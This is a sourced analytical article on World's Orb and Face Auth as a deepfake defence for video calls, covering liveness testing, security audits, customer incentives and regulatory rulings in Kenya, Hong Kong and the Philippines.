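Laboratories usually test liveness checks against ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for presentation attack detection (PAD). The laboratory presents many photos, videos and masks and counts how many the system accepts. It also counts how many real people the system rejects, because a system could block every fake by rejecting everyone.

Biometric Update's *iBeta biometric PAD evaluations grow in global prominence* describes such an independent evaluation as one of the few assurances a customer can get. iBeta, a testing laboratory, issues letters to suppliers whose products pass. It designed its newest test partly in response to fraud with AI-generated faces, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

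No such letter for World's tools seems to be public. The tools might well pass, and World may have private test results, but the lack of a public result matters because Deep Face relies heavily on its liveness check. Even a pass would leave some attacks untested, because the standard covers what someone puts in front of the camera, not synthetic video that a modified phone feeds directly to the app.

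### What the auditors examined

The most detailed outside review of the Orb comes from Trail of Bits, a security firm that Tools for Humanity hired. *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review* (Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap, 2024) describes three weeks of work in August 2023, with full access to the source code and two test Orbs. The reviewers mainly checked privacy claims, such as that the iris code is the only personal data to leave the Orb during a default enrolment. They found nothing that contradicted those claims and no flaw that an attacker could directly exploit to break them.

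The auditors did find twelve lesser or potential problems. The most serious involved memory errors in the software that reads the QR code on a person's phone at the start of enrolment. An attacker might have been able to use a malicious barcode to run their own program on the Orb. The auditors did not try to build that attack, and Tools for Humanity fixed the problem. Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023) lists seven of the problems as resolved, three as partly resolved and two as unresolved.

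Biometric Update's *Worldcoin security audit shows safe biometrics handling, limited data collection* took the review as good news about privacy, which seems fair. The review is much less relevant to deepfakes. The auditors could not fully test the Orb's neural network software, and the agreed scope excluded the hardware, the company's servers and the component that produced the Orb's signatures. Deep Face depends on nobody being able to forge those signatures. The review also covered the Orb's software a year before World piloted Face Auth.

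Another security firm, Least Authority, reviewed the cryptography. Its *Worldcoin Protocol Cryptography* (2023) lists three issues. In one, the auditors judged that World's zero-knowledge proofs were insecure because of how the project generated the public numbers they rely on. In this type of proof system, anyone who learns the secret values behind those numbers can forge a proof, and so could pass as a World ID holder. Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review)* (2024), which covers the system that splits iris codes between several parties, lists only one issue, the use of outside software with known vulnerabilities.

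Least Authority's later work came closer to the video call products. Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade* (2025) examined how people keep their biometric data on their own phones, and *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Second Review* (2025) re-examined part of the cryptography behind it. Tools for Humanity requested both reviews. Neither tested whether people could fool the face comparison.

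Companies normally pay for their own security audits, and payment does not make the findings wrong. However, the company also agrees with the auditor on what to cover, so it is useful to check what they left out.

### A World ID for $30

People have also tried to get around the system by buying someone else's credential. *Worldcoin isn’t as bad as it sounds*, a Blockworks opinion column about the project's early expansion, describes a black market where a World ID could apparently be bought for as little as $30. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many people sold theirs then or do so now.

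Face Auth partly addresses this problem, because a buyer's selfie would not match the seller's Orb image. Apps that don't require a new selfie don't have this protection. A seller could also rent out the credential and take the selfie whenever the renter needed one. That might work for buying concert tickets or getting a dating badge, but not for impersonating an executive on Zoom.

### Converts, analysts and a competitor

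The interviewer for TechRadar's *‘The face thing is probably going to break’* was sceptical at first, but after talking to Sada he was starting to think that the Orb was "something that we're all going to have to take seriously". He doesn't mention trying to fool it, so his change of mind shows that Sada is persuasive but is little evidence that the product works.

The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026) concludes that the Zoom system "works technically", also without citing a test. But it argues that ordinary deepfake detectors will remain the practical choice for most meetings because so few Zoom users have visited an Orb. It suggests that a Wall Street trading desk might accept the legal risk for a $100 million deal, but that a European public body almost certainly would not.

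Matt Moynahan, chief executive of GetReal Security, is much harsher. In Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*, he objects that World built its system to give consumers digital IDs in exchange for cryptocurrency, and that it relies on one kind of biometric at one point in time. His company competes with World, which gives him an obvious reason to criticize it. But he is right about timing, because a Zoom badge can outlast the check behind it by a day or more. World responds that the new World ID lets companies replace compromised keys. It also points to the session feature, though it is unclear whether the Zoom product uses it.

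Axios quotes unnamed analysts who called the program "problematic on many levels". The phrase comes from the research firm Forrester's *The Web Needs A Way Of Proving That You’re A Real Person*, which is about the July 2023 launch. Deep Face did not exist then, so Forrester was not assessing it. Forrester's complaints included proprietary technology, unclear vetting of Orb operators, and iris scans that may reject someone who has been drinking. The last is a nuisance at enrolment but irrelevant to Deep Face, which compares only faces.

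Forrester returned to the subject around the time of the American launch. Its *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that simple tricks can defeat iris scanners, citing hackers who fooled a Samsung phone with a photograph of an eye and a contact lens. World replied that the Orb has thermal sensors, tamper monitoring and fraud checks, which make attacks costly and complex. A phone's iris scanner is a poor guide to a device with many more sensors, but World gave no figure for how often its defences fail.

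A better objection in the same piece is that other companies already offer liveness checks and document checks on ordinary phones. World says that more than half of the world's population lacks an ID that can be verified digitally, and that documents cannot guarantee uniqueness. This is a reasonable answer for a global network but a weaker one for an employer. Deep Face needs a trustworthy picture to compare against, but the picture doesn't have to come from a device that scans irises. An employer already knows its staff and could in principle photograph them and sign the pictures itself.

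Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wrote an essay on the problem in 2023. Roberts (2023) reads it as calling World a worthy attempt with very real risks, and adds that the company deserves the benefit of the doubt for now. Forrester instead reads it as explaining why Worldcoin isn't the answer.

### Customers who bought the token

Some financial firms are trying World's Zoom product. Abrams lists Bain Capital, VanEck Funds, OpenExchange and Outtake as "design partners", and Torpey adds Pantera Capital. A design partner normally helps shape a product and may not have committed to using it widely. World has not yet named a bank as a customer.

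Two of these firms also have a financial interest in World's success. Bain Capital's crypto arm bought WLD, World's token, in a $135 million sale in May 2025, Torpey reports. Pantera led the $52.5 million sale in July 2026, which Bain's crypto arm also joined. WLD has lost about 95% of its value since its peak, so anyone still holding it would welcome news that large companies are adopting World ID, and firms that hold it can help create that news by adopting World ID themselves.

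The two firms' decision to try the product is weak evidence that it works. It would be weak even if they had not bought tokens, because a company can use a security product for years without facing the attack it is meant to stop. The firms may still have good reasons to like the product. Investment firms are tempting targets for fraud, and putting an Orb in the office takes some trouble. An investor may also know more about a product than outsiders do. Torpey reports no token purchases by the other three partners. None of the five appears to have published results.

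### What the courts and regulators objected to

Kenya's case went furthest. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled against the project on 5 May 2025. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, she found that people's consent was invalid because it was induced with cryptocurrency, and that the project had not properly assessed the risks of collecting their data. According to the law firm Michalsons, she gave the Worldcoin companies seven days to delete all biometric data collected from Kenyan residents, supervised by the country's data protection commissioner. She also barred further collection. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, later welcomed the deletion of the data.

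A year earlier, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had ordered the project to stop scanning people there. According to the commissioner's official statement (PCPD, 2024), the project had scanned 8,302 people. The commissioner called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive", and also unfair, in part because the privacy notice and consent form were not available in Chinese. Blockhead's *Hong Kong Cracks Down on Worldcoin's Data Collection Practices* (2024) includes the Worldcoin Foundation's response. In 2026, Biometric Update still listed Hong Kong among the places where World faced a ban or other enforcement.

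In October 2025 the Philippines' National Privacy Commission issued a cease-and-desist order. Like the Kenyan court, it objected to the tokens, which it said amounted to "undue influence" on people's consent, Torpey reports.

These decisions were based on consent and how much data World collected. They did not measure how well an Orb recognises people or whether a deepfake could get past Face Auth. The Hong Kong commissioner came closest to addressing effectiveness by saying that "less privacy-intrusive means" of verification existed, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024). World could answer that a simpler check can't tell whether someone has enrolled before. That is a good answer for ticket sales, but on a work call it matters little whether the finance director has a second World ID.

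The rulings limit where the tools can be useful. The Arup employee whom fraudsters deceived worked in Hong Kong, and under the order, colleagues there could not get badges at a local Orb. A company with staff in such places has to make exceptions for them or fly them elsewhere to enrol.

None of the three decisions dealt with employers. An employer might avoid the problem of tokens by not offering them, but staff who fear for their jobs may still not feel free to refuse the scan.

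Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots* asks why a system designed for privacy keeps getting into trouble with privacy regulators. This must be partly because World's cryptography protects data after it is collected, while many of the regulators' complaints are about how World persuaded people to provide it.

Sada's comparison with Touch ID does not address those complaints. Altman made a similar argument at a privacy conference in 2025, according to IAPP, saying that people need time to get comfortable with new technology. Both may be right about public unease, but familiarity wouldn't resolve the Kenyan court's objection. The people whose data it ordered deleted had already agreed to the scan, and the court objected to how the project had obtained their agreement.

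### "Everything is open source and auditable"

Sada's other reply is that outsiders can inspect the system. World has become more open since 2023, when Forrester called the Orb's hardware and software proprietary. By 2025, IAPP described the Orb as open-sourced.

Published code lets a programmer check whether the software is written to delete an image after sending it to the phone, and look for mistakes like the one in the barcode reader. If World quietly changed this code to keep the images, somebody would probably notice.

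But you can't tell from the published code what is running on the Orb in your local shopping centre. World could publish one version and install another, or someone could tamper with a single device. Czarnota and colleagues had full access to the code but did not vouch for Orbs in the field. To check one, an outsider would need a way to compare its installed software with the published version, and would have to trust the hardware that reports which software is installed. You also can't tell from the code whether the organisations that hold pieces of the iris codes are secretly combining them.

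The code doesn't contain an error rate either. If one liveness check accepts one mask in 50 and another accepts one in 5,000, the two programs could still look almost identical, because the difference may lie in millions of numbers that the software learned from examples. Measuring the error rate requires making many masks and testing them.

### Selling the fakes and the remedy

Altman runs OpenAI, which makes tools for generating realistic video, and he co-founded and chairs the company that sells a defence against such video. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) quotes the cryptocurrency critic Molly White, who in 2023 mocked "the same guy" making the AI and selling the solution. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users* reports that a former employee said Altman was "creating the disease" and also wanted to create the cure.

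The charge became more concrete in September 2025, when OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app. Torpey writes that realistic fake videos of Altman quickly filled the feed. Biometric Update's *Tale of two platforms sees Sora flood web with deepfakes* reports that the app reached a million downloads within five days. It also cites a World post warning that 90% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2026. World gains customers if people believe that warning, so the forecast needs support from a source with no commercial interest in it.

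Sada does not seem to have answered the charge directly. His closest reply, which Nusca reports, is his remark to Fortune that "you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo". This responds to the fear that Altman will see people's data, and the design and the 2023 audit give Sada's claim some support. It does not address whether Altman should profit from both businesses.

A fairer defence is that the fakes would exist without OpenAI. Fraudsters deceived the Arup employee more than a year before Sora 2 came out, and many other companies make video generators. Finance departments would still need a way to check who is on a call if OpenAI closed Sora. Altman's two roles are a good reason to want outside tests of World's products, but not evidence that the products fail.
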